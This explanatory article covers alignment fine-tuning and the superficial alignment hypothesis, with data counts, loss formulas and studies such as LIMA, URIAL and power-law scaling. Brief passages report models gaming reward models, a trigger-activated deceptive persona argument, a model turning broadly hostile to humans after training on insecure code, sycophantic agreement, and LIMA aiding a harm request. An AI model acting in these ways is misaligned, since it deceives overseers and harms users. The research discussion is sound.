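# How much of alignment fine-tuning data actually matters

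## How alignment fine-tuning works and how its data is measured

Alignment fine-tuning is the training that turns a language model from a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. It comes after pretraining, which uses most of the computing and nearly all of the data. Fine-tuning uses example answers, comparisons between answers and automatic checks of answers. Many developers call the whole process post-training.

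Recent open recipes use hundreds of thousands to millions of such examples, and researchers disagree about how many of them matter. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis hold that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that alignment only teaches which format or style to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to make this hypothesis precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. If the hypothesis is right, most of the examples should be unnecessary. The disagreement matters in practice because careful human judgement costs far more than text from the web.

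### The training stages

A language model assigns probabilities to each possible next token, a chunk of a word or a whole word, based on the tokens before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts tokens well across web pages, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Each pretraining item is a passage of text.

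The result is a base model, which behaves like a capable autocomplete. Lambert illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes it with "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning that model, answers in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

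**Supervised fine-tuning** starts the change. Each item pairs a prompt with the response the developers want, for instance a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish together with a finished poem. When the prompts are instructions, the usual name is instruction tuning. The objective is still next-token prediction, now applied to the response. For a prompt $x$ and a wanted response $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

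$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to each token. The loss has no term for how good the demonstration is, so the model imitates a poor answer as readily as a fine one.

**Training on preferences** teaches a model qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can specify. A preference pair holds a prompt, two responses and a label saying which is better. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One response describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful landing, and the other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. A labeller with the child in mind would choose the second response.

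To turn such labels into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a number called its reward. As Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, set it out, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference of their rewards:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the response $y_w$ is preferred to the response $y_l$. Suppose the rocket answer has reward 2 and the Apollo answer has reward 1. The difference is 1, the odds are $e^1 \approx 2.72$ to 1, and the probability that the rocket answer is preferred is $2.72/3.72$, or about 73%. Adding ten to both rewards would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

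A reward model is a language model that developers train to produce these numbers. Its loss on one pair is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the labelled winner. For the moon-landing pair, it is 0.31. If the labeller had recorded the choice backwards, the penalty would be 1.31, and the correction to the rewards would be nearly three times as strong and in the wrong direction.

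In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses the model in training writes. If the reference model writes a response 1% of the time and the model in training writes it 4% of the time, the log-ratio for that response is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

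A divergence budget caps this average, and the coefficient $\beta$ has a similar effect by penalizing it. Both limit how far the model's output probabilities can move, regardless of the number of examples or training steps. Developers want such a limit because a reward model only approximates what people prefer, and a model trained without a limit can learn to produce bad responses that score well.

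Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs. For each response $y$ to the prompt, define

$$h(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss on one pair is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

This is the reward-model loss with the reward of a response replaced by $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the response has become since training began. At the start both logarithms are zero, so the loss treats the two responses in every pair as equally likely to be preferred and equals 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response's logarithm rises relative to the rejected one's. This can happen even while the preferred response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. DPO also takes less compute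 than reinforcement learning. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, needed about 4 hours on one computing node for DPO and about 28 hours on two nodes for reinforcement learning against a reward model. DPO had slightly higher average scores, but they had not tuned the reward model, so the comparison on quality is rough.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** applies where a program can check the answer. Each item is a prompt with something to check against, and it need not contain a model response. For example, an item could be a toy problem from Vergara-Browne and colleagues, "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", with five as the reference answer. In Tülu 3, a correct answer earned a reward of 10 and a wrong one earned 0. Olmo 3, a later model family from the same institute, widened the range of checks (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).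 Its training used a rule-based comparison for maths, test cases for code, and small functions that test whether a response obeys constraints in the prompt. General chat has no such check, so an LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, gave a score between 0 and 1.

The Olmo 3 algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. If all the answers succeed or all fail, the differences are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. Before training their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team therefore generated eight answers to each prompt and removed every prompt that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time.

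At this stage, Lambert and colleagues kept the KL penalty, and when they loosened it, the average score across their benchmarks usually fell. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty and report neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. But they also changed the algorithm and broadened the mix of tasks, so the two results don't show when a limit on divergence is necessary.

### How large the datasets are

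The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams released their data, so it can be counted exactly. The figures for Olmo 3 Instruct demonstrations and pairs come from *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which reuses both datasets.

| Recipe | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 939,344 | 271,409 | 29,946 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 939,344 | 334,302 | 29,946 |
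| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 104,869 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 171,950 |

Lambert estimates that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that made the three-stage recipe standard, was trained on roughly 10,000 demonstrations and 100,000 preference comparisons. Since then, demonstration sets have grown about a hundredfold or more, while preference sets have grown only two- or threefold.

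These numbers are still small compared with pretraining. The Olmo 3 base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a "midtraining" stage and another 50 or 100 billion to handle long documents. That is about 2.6 million pretraining tokens for every demonstration in the Olmo 3 Think 7B data and about 30 million for every preference pair. The gap is smaller when both sides are measured in tokens, because each demonstration includes a reasoning trace that can be thousands of tokens long.

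The stages are less distinct than the ratios make them look. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the base model for fine-tuning. If such a model then needs few demonstrations to become an assistant, that is partly because it has already seen demonstrations in midtraining.

The counts don't measure human effort either. For most of the Tülu 3 preference pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The Olmo 3 Think pairs were labelled without a grader, by treating the response from a 32-billion-parameter model as preferred and the response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family as rejected. The totals also include repetition. About 753,000 of the Olmo 3 Think demonstrations come from a maths collection that repeats each problem sixteen times with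 different solutions, which implies about 47,000 distinct problems.

### What an example is worth

The question of how much data matters contains three separate questions, and each needs its own experiment.

- **Would fewer examples do?** Train on random subsets of different sizes and compare them with the full set.
- **Would chosen examples do?** Compare a selected subset with a random subset of the same size.
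- **Do wrong labels do harm?** Keep the examples and their number fixed and corrupt some of the labels.

An answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Even if a thousand hand-picked examples work better than fifty thousand ordinary ones, a different thousand might not. Removing a random half of a dataset might not make the trained model any worse, even if flipping a modest share of the labels would.

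Behind all three lies the marginal value of an example, the change in score from adding it. Write $S(D)$ for the score a model reaches after training on dataset $D$. The marginal value of an example $z$ is then

$$v(z) = S(D \cup \{z\}) - S(D)$$

In practice, no one can measure the marginal value of a single example among a million. Lambert and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning of their 70B model three times on identical data, changing only the random seed, and got average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Because scores vary this much by chance, researchers have to add or remove large blocks of data to measure an effect. Shen and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a preference dataset to make this kind of measurement, by reporting how much better a model performs when trained on the full set than on 10 to 25% of it.

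The definition also implies that an example's value depends on the rest of the data, the state of the model and the training method. Ettinger and colleagues started with a 7B model that averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on responses from the 32-billion-parameter model mentioned above lowered the average to 64.5. When they used the same responses as the preferred halves of preference pairs, with the much weaker model supplying the rejected halves, the average rose to 72.9. They conjecture that these responses were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from, so imitating them hurt, but that the contrast with far worse responses was still informative.

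### Four yardsticks

Everything so far has left $S$ open, and the choice of score can reverse the verdict. Researchers use four main kinds.

The most direct way to evaluate a model is to have people read two responses and choose the one they prefer. This is slow and costly, and annotators don't always agree. Shen and colleagues cite agreement of 73% between annotators on general instructions and 76% in a summarisation project. Other evaluations replace the human reader with an LLM judge. AlpacaEval 2, a common example, reports how often the judge prefers the tested model's response to a baseline's, corrected for length. Some benchmarks have right answers, such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Safety tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests, and some also check that it still answers harmless requests that resemble them.

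Lambert and colleagues removed one block of demonstrations at a time from the data for their 8B model and repeated the supervised fine-tuning.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 (LLM judge) | GSM8K (right answers) | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 12.4 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 7.5 | 75.8 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 12.4 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| Without maths data | 12.0 | 64.1 | 93.5 |

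The full set includes 100,000 real conversations between users and chatbots from WildChat. They add 4.9 points to the LLM-judge score, a large part of the total, but only 0.4 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, and they lower the safety score. Someone who looked only at GSM8K would conclude that the WildChat and safety examples, more than a fifth of the demonstrations, do almost nothing, while someone who looked only at the safety average would keep just the safety data.

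Whole training stages show the same pattern. In the 32B Olmo 3.1 Instruct model, the reinforcement learning stage raised the score on AIME 2025, a hard maths competition, from 23.3 to 57.9, but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8. The preference stage before it raised the AlpacaEval score by 27.5 points but lowered the safety score from 92.1 to 88.9. Even scores on benchmarks with right answers can move in opposite directions. As Lambert and colleagues trained on larger shares of their demonstrations, the average score kept rising while the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell.

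The benchmarks also differ in precision. Ettinger and colleagues found a typical standard deviation across repeated runs of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point drop after pruning would therefore be much stronger evidence of a real loss on MMLU than on AlpacaEval.

Scores from LLM judges are also harder to interpret when a language model has labelled the training data. Preference training raised the 8B Tülu 3 model's AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5, but GPT-4o had rated most of the training pairs. Some of that gain may reflect how language models rate answers more than how people do. Human votes could separate the two, but the benchmark suites that guided Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 don't include any.

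## The view that alignment brings out what pretraining taught

Pretraining data includes forum quarrels, sales pitches and patient explanations, so a base model can continue any of them. Users want an assistant to give the patient explanation every time. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis think fine-tuning does little more than make the model respond that way.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA* and provided its best-known evidence. They proposed that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that alignment only shows it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" in conversation, meaning which part of the range of text it can already produce. If the hypothesis is correct, and alignment is largely about learning style, they reasoned that "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

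### The hypothesis and its corollary

The hypothesis about where abilities come from could be true without the corollary about how many examples it takes to make them usable, and vice versa.

Even if a base model could already write in every style and solve every problem an assistant will ever face, its developers would still have to convey which behaviour they want in which situation, including when to refuse, how long an answer should be, and what to do when a user changes the subject halfway through. If there are very many such situations and they have little in common, this could take a million examples, even if none of them taught the model a new skill. The hypothesis would then be true but the corollary false. Zhou and colleagues' wording is consistent with this, because the corollary depends on the extra condition that alignment is largely about style.

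The corollary could also be true because fine-tuning teaches new things quickly. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no training example had shown it doing so. The model had learned German in pretraining, but it learned the fact about Pangolin in fine-tuning, and paraphrases of one statement were enough to teach it. If fine-tuning could teach most of what assistants need this easily, small datasets would suffice and the hypothesis would be wrong.

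So showing that a thousand examples are enough supports the corollary directly but the hypothesis only indirectly. Tests on models without any fine-tuning are better evidence for the hypothesis. *LIMA* doesn't precisely define the hypothesis's key words, "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who propose a definition measured in bits, attribute much of the later dispute to this lack of precision. Some critics take the hypothesis to predict that performance will level off after very little fine-tuning, so they count every further gain as evidence against it.

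### A thousand examples

The LIMA training set contains exactly 1,000 prompts with responses, about a thousandth of the number of demonstrations in Tülu 3.

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
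| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the LIMA team | 200 | 334 |

The set contains about 750,000 tokens, nearly half of them from wikiHow articles. The team chose widely varied prompts with responses in a consistent style. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they took high-scoring questions and the top answer to each. They discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. In the responses they wrote themselves, they kept a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

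They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on this set for 15 passes, with no preference data and no reinforcement learning. Developers usually decide when to stop training by checking how well the model predicts held-out text. Here that measure got worse while the answers got better, so the team picked a version of the model by hand, using 50 further prompts. The count of a thousand examples therefore leaves out a good deal of human judgement.

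For the main test, the team collected one response from each system to 300 new prompts, 230 written by a second group of authors and 70 taken from Reddit. Crowd workers compared two responses at a time and marked one, or neither, as significantly better. They preferred LIMA's response or marked neither as significantly better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

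A forum post titled *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* objects that these figures lump ties together with wins. It gives the shares separately, and the ties follow by subtraction:

| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

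The objection is fair, since "equal or preferred in 43% of cases" means that GPT-4 won 57% of the time, about three times as often as LIMA did. But the hypothesis doesn't require LIMA to beat GPT-4. The two systems differ in pretraining as well as in alignment, so GPT-4's lead could come from a better base model. For the same reason, LIMA's respectable results against Bard aren't strong evidence for the hypothesis.

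Only the comparison with Alpaca holds the base model fixed. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset, and crowd workers preferred LIMA's responses twice as often as the Alpaca model's. This is the study's best evidence that a small set can be enough. But the two datasets differ in quality as well as size, because another language model generated the Alpaca examples. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether 52,000 careful examples would have beaten LIMA's thousand.

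The systems LIMA was compared with also date from April 2023. Developers have since trained assistants on millions of demonstrations, and we can't tell from LIMA's results how a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples would compare with those.

The post's other main complaint is that the team ran no standard benchmarks. One commenter replied that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, and another that tests such as MMLU measure capabilities that alignment training barely changes. But the dispute is about whether alignment training changes capabilities. If the hypothesis is right, LLaMA should score about the same on tests with right answers whether it is fine-tuned on 1,000 examples or 52,000, and running those tests would have been an easy and direct check. A vote on which of two answers reads better is more sensitive to style, which everyone agrees fine-tuning can change.

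### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues ran smaller experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained each model on 2,000 examples, because results with 1,000 were less stable for a model of this size, and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 6.

For diversity, they compared filtered Stack Exchange answers, which cover all sorts of questions, with wikiHow articles, which cover only "how to" questions. Stack Exchange gave significantly higher scores, though the team notes that the two sources may differ in other ways. For quality, they compared filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and filtering raised the score by half a point. For quantity, they kept doubling the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data, up to sixteenfold, and the scores stayed flat.

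The flat line is the most striking of these results, but the grading scheme limits what it can show. ChatGPT graded the responses, and its instructions reserved the top grade for those that made information easy to read with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model can learn to do that from a couple of thousand examples and then have little left to gain on this scale. So the experiment supports the claim that format is quick to learn, but it gives much weaker evidence about accuracy. Critics who count right answers have found gains that continue along a power law. All the added data also came from a single source, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding new kinds of examples.

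The team did try adding a new kind of example, conversations of more than one exchange. The original thousand examples included none, and in 6 of 10 test conversations LIMA stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. The team then added 30 dialogues, writing ten and adapting twenty from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned again from the base model. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In a similar experiment, adding six examples with elaborate formatting greatly improved LIMA's responses to requests such as a marketing plan with prescribed headings, although none of the six was a marketing plan.

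These tests are small, and the team graded the conversations itself. Still, the size of the change is hard to explain unless the base model could already keep track of a conversation, because thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach that from nothing. The result fits the corollary less well, since a thousand good examples had left a gap in an ordinary use of a chatbot. Filling that gap took only thirty more, but if there are thousands of such gaps, filling them all would take many examples.

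### Thirteen safety examples

Safety is one area where LIMA's gaps matter. Its training set included 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content, each paired with a response that refused in part or in full and explained why. When tested on 30 sensitive prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80% of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused a plain request for a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something undetectable into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a sedating antihistamine and explained how to give it.

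The test had only ten malicious prompts, so the true rate of safe responses to them could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The *MetaAI* post adds that the LIMA team selected most of the test prompts and never gave them to the rival systems, so there is nothing to compare the 80% with. It also argues that the main purpose of RLHF is to make harmful output rare. A vote on ordinary prompts doesn't measure how often harmful output occurs, so a chatbot that gives slightly better answers but abuses one user in ten could win.

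The post also argues that a small set of demonstrations can't secure good behaviour even in principle. Pretraining data includes text by deceptive people, and a deceptive character who behaves well until some trigger appears would produce the same demonstrations as an honest one. A commenter replied that eliminating harmful responses was never part of the hypothesis. The post's author then directed the criticism at the corollary instead, arguing that if the corollary is false, so is the hypothesis, but conceded that *LIMA* never specifies what counts as tuning a model "sufficiently".

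That inference fails because the corollary doesn't follow from the hypothesis. LIMA's safety record looks like a case where the hypothesis holds but the corollary doesn't. The model could evidently refuse, since it did so when the harm was explicit, but it hadn't learned from 13 examples where its developers wanted the line between answering and refusing. That was too little data by any standard a company would apply to a public product, and Zhou and colleagues themselves say that LIMA is less robust than such products.

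### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how alignment changes the probabilities of single tokens. They had Llama 2 Chat, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, answer 1,000 questions, taking the most likely token at each step. For every position in each answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

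The token the chat model chose was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. At many of the remaining positions, the chat model chose a word of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" or "Remember". Words that carried facts mostly ranked first in both models. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Two other pairs of base and fine-tuned models showed the same pattern.

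The figures are less decisive than they sound. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens that the base model would have been unlikely to choose. The base model also predicted each token from the chat model's answer so far, and a good opening makes the rest easier to predict. Lin and colleagues see this as support for their case, since it means the right opening is enough to draw out the knowledge. But the method doesn't show that the base model would have produced that opening on its own.

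Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) use chess to illustrate the general problem in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

They then tested whether the change is complicated for language models, by writing it out by hand. Their three rules raise the probability of ending the answer as it gets longer, penalise tokens that the answer already contains, and adjust the probabilities of 15 particular words by a fixed amount. For instance, they make "I" and "should" less likely, because base models tend to use these words to begin mistaken refusals. At each step, the probability of a word $w$ after the text $x$ becomes

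$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They compared the result with the same base model, Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the LIMA data, using an LLM judge. The base model with the rules won 24.4% of the comparisons, and without them it won 2.4%. A model that loses three times in four isn't a good assistant, but three rules that contain no information about any topic closed a fair part of the gap.

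Another of their experiments is, to my mind's measure of such evidence, harder to explain away.

Hewitt and colleagues deleted the instructions from the LIMA data and fine-tuned on the responses alone, so the training could not teach the model which response belongs to which instruction. The model still won 43.3% of comparisons against one trained on the full pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality. Evidently, the base model had already learned to link instructions with their responses. When the researchers measured this directly, the base model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning.

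The pretraining data may already have contained instruction data, which could explain the result. A repeat of the experiment guarded against this by using an early OLMo model, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data, and the win rate was 43.7%. Olmo 3 and other recent models get instruction data before fine-tuning starts, so the same experiment on them would be less informative.

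### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

If a pretrained model already has the abilities, a good prompt should bring them out. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt made up of general instructions and three example questions with answers. The answers are written in the style of a commercial chatbot, with a greeting, numbered points and a friendly summary at the end. One is a refusal to help torture a friend who stole money. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then graded responses to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety.

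| Base model | Without examples | With URIAL | Official fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Two of the three base models scored higher with the prompt than their fine-tuned versions did. Lin and colleagues concluded that when the base model is strong, fine-tuning may matter less than people had believed, though they added that it may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

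Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, an established test in which each question has a follow-up. Most of the fine-tuned versions scored higher than the base models with URIAL, and some of the largest gaps were in the strongest models. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let the team use, averaged 6.50 out of 10 with the URIAL prompt, while the released version averaged 8.99. Much of the difference came from the follow-up questions, on which the base version averaged 5.04, compared with 7.96 on the first questions.

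Part of that weakness comes from the prompt, which contains no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44 on the follow-ups, still well below its fine-tuned version's 7.73. They also found that the three examples help less than had been thought. With URIAL's settings for choosing tokens, which always pick the most likely one and penalise repetition, the Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first questions without examples and 7.00 with them. This weakens the case for URIAL but supports the hypothesis, because a base model that can follow instructions without examples needs even less teaching.

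A remaining gap between the prompted base model and the fine-tuned model is harder to interpret. A supporter of the hypothesis can always reply that a better prompt would have closed it, since failing to bring out an ability doesn't prove its absence. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute with prompting experiments, even though they can support it.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether a base model can produce the same answers as its fine-tuned version. They used open-ended questions, such as how to improve one's time management, and measured the similarity of two answers as the number of distinct word stems they share divided by the number that appear in either. Llama 2 Chat's own answers to the same question vary, so the target was their average similarity to each other, which was 0.34 on one set of 50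 questions. They then drew five answers from the prompted base model and kept the one closest to the chat model's. With the best prompt, the similarity reached 0.33. On a second set, of 434 contested questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

The best prompt, however, included a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question. The result therefore shows that the base model can write such an answer from an outline, but not that it would have chosen that content itself. The comparison also sets the best of five attempts against an average. With the ordinary URIAL prompt and no summary, the base model scored 4.34 out of 5 for helpfulness on the first set, and the chat model scored 4.94. Lake and colleagues tested open models of 7 billion parameters and left out coding and summarisation, so their evidence covers advice and discussion but not harder tasks.

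Lake and colleagues' analysis of content is more persuasive. Earlier researchers had worried that alignment makes answers less varied, and Lake and colleagues confirmed that the chat model's repeated answers resembled each other more than the base model's did. But each answer was longer and tended to combine points that the base model spread over several attempts. On contested questions, the base model mostly argued yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. Most of what the chat model left out was unhelpful. These findings are close to what the hypothesis predicts, because fine-tuning selected and combined material that the base model could already produce.

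### From formats to characters

Alignment seems to select more than format. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant.

This helps to explain a result that a theory of formats would not predict. When researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it began to express a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training examples served as evidence about the kind of character who would write such code. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, writing it no longer implied malice, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they warn that interpretable features may come disproportionately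 from pretraining, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

On this version of the view, pretraining supplies bad traits as well as useful ones, so a small dataset can do harm as easily as good. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), for example, identifies two groups of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in Llama 3.1 8B that are involved when the model goes along with a user's stated opinion. Seven of the ten most important heads in one group, and nine of ten in the other, were the same in the base model and the fine-tuned one. Post-training barely changed how the model retrieves answers, but it amplified the components that carry the user's opinion.

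## The view that fine-tuning teaches and more data keeps helping

Most of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from tests of how well an answer reads. Its critics prefer tests with right answers, where scores often keep rising long after the first thousand fine-tuning examples. They conclude that fine-tuning teaches skills, or at least improves them too much for the change to be called "style".

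### A power law in the number of examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured the effect of more data directly. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, using 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples and stopping earlier if the dataset ran out. The tasks were grade-school maths, multi-step reasoning, coding, and following precise instructions. The two training sets for instruction following were Conifer, whose prompts contain many constraints, and Dolly, whose prompts are plainer.

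In every case the scores roughly followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on maths, $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. Using ten times as many examples therefore multiplies the score by $10^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.35, whatever the starting point. The curve gives 35.5% at 100 examples. At 1,000 it gives 48.0%, while the model scored 46.5%. The curve gives 62.4% at 7,500 examples, which is the whole training set.

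The return on data varies a lot by task. These figures follow from the fitted constants for Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Curve's score at 1,000 examples | Effect of ten times the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 48% | × 1.35 |
| Multi-step questions | 28% | × 1.34 |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 56% | × 1.21 |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 43% | × 1.12 |
| Coding | 36% | × 1.10 |

The fits are rough. On multi-step questions, a model that the team trained on 1,000 examples for another comparison scored 36% rather than 28%. That test has only 100 questions. The maths curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, so it must flatten before then.

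Even where the law holds, the benefit of each additional example falls quickly. Between 100 and 1,000 maths examples, each hundred adds about 1.4 points on average. Between 1,000 and 7,500, each hundred adds about 0.2. Reports that most of the gain comes early and reports that the score keeps rising can therefore both be true, depending on where the experiment stops. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about a power law for validation loss (the loss on held-out examples), which is consistent with both LIMA's success and the later gains.

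To check whether the models were just getting better at laying out their answers, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set. This is their best evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only changes style. They also report that total mistakes correlate more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors, but for maths the difference is small (an $r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93) and they compared only four levels of training.

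### Using facts from after pretraining

The same team tested whether a fine-tuned model can use knowledge it couldn't have learned in pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff for Llama 3 8B's pretraining data, and wrote a direct question and a multi-step question about each. A direct question might be which artist had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. The matching multi-step question would be who that artist's father is, which requires the model to combine the news with older knowledge.

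They compared the base model with a version, labelled "practised" in the table below, that they had first fine-tuned on older multi-step questions. They then gave both models the news, either by fine-tuning them further on the direct questions or by putting it in the prompt.

| Model | Direct questions correct | Multi-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no news | 8% | 12% |
| Practised, no news | 32% | 27% |
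| Base, fine-tuned on the news | 65% | 37% |
| Practised, fine-tuned on the news | 81% | 55% |
| Base, news in the prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Practised, news in the prompt | 86% | 71% |

After fine-tuning on the news, the direct scores mostly reflect memorisation, because the models had trained on those questions. The multi-step scores are more informative. Practice on older questions, which contained none of the news, raised the multi-step scores by 18 points when the model learned the news through fine-tuning and by 37 points when the news was in the prompt.

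Some of that gain may come from learning to answer questions at all. With the news in the prompt, the base model got 34% of the multi-step questions right and the practised model got 71%. A base model fine-tuned on LIMA's thousand chat examples got 48%, more than a third of the way from the first score to the second. The practised model also got 32% of the direct questions right before it had seen any news, which suggests that some answers were guessable or had leaked into pretraining.

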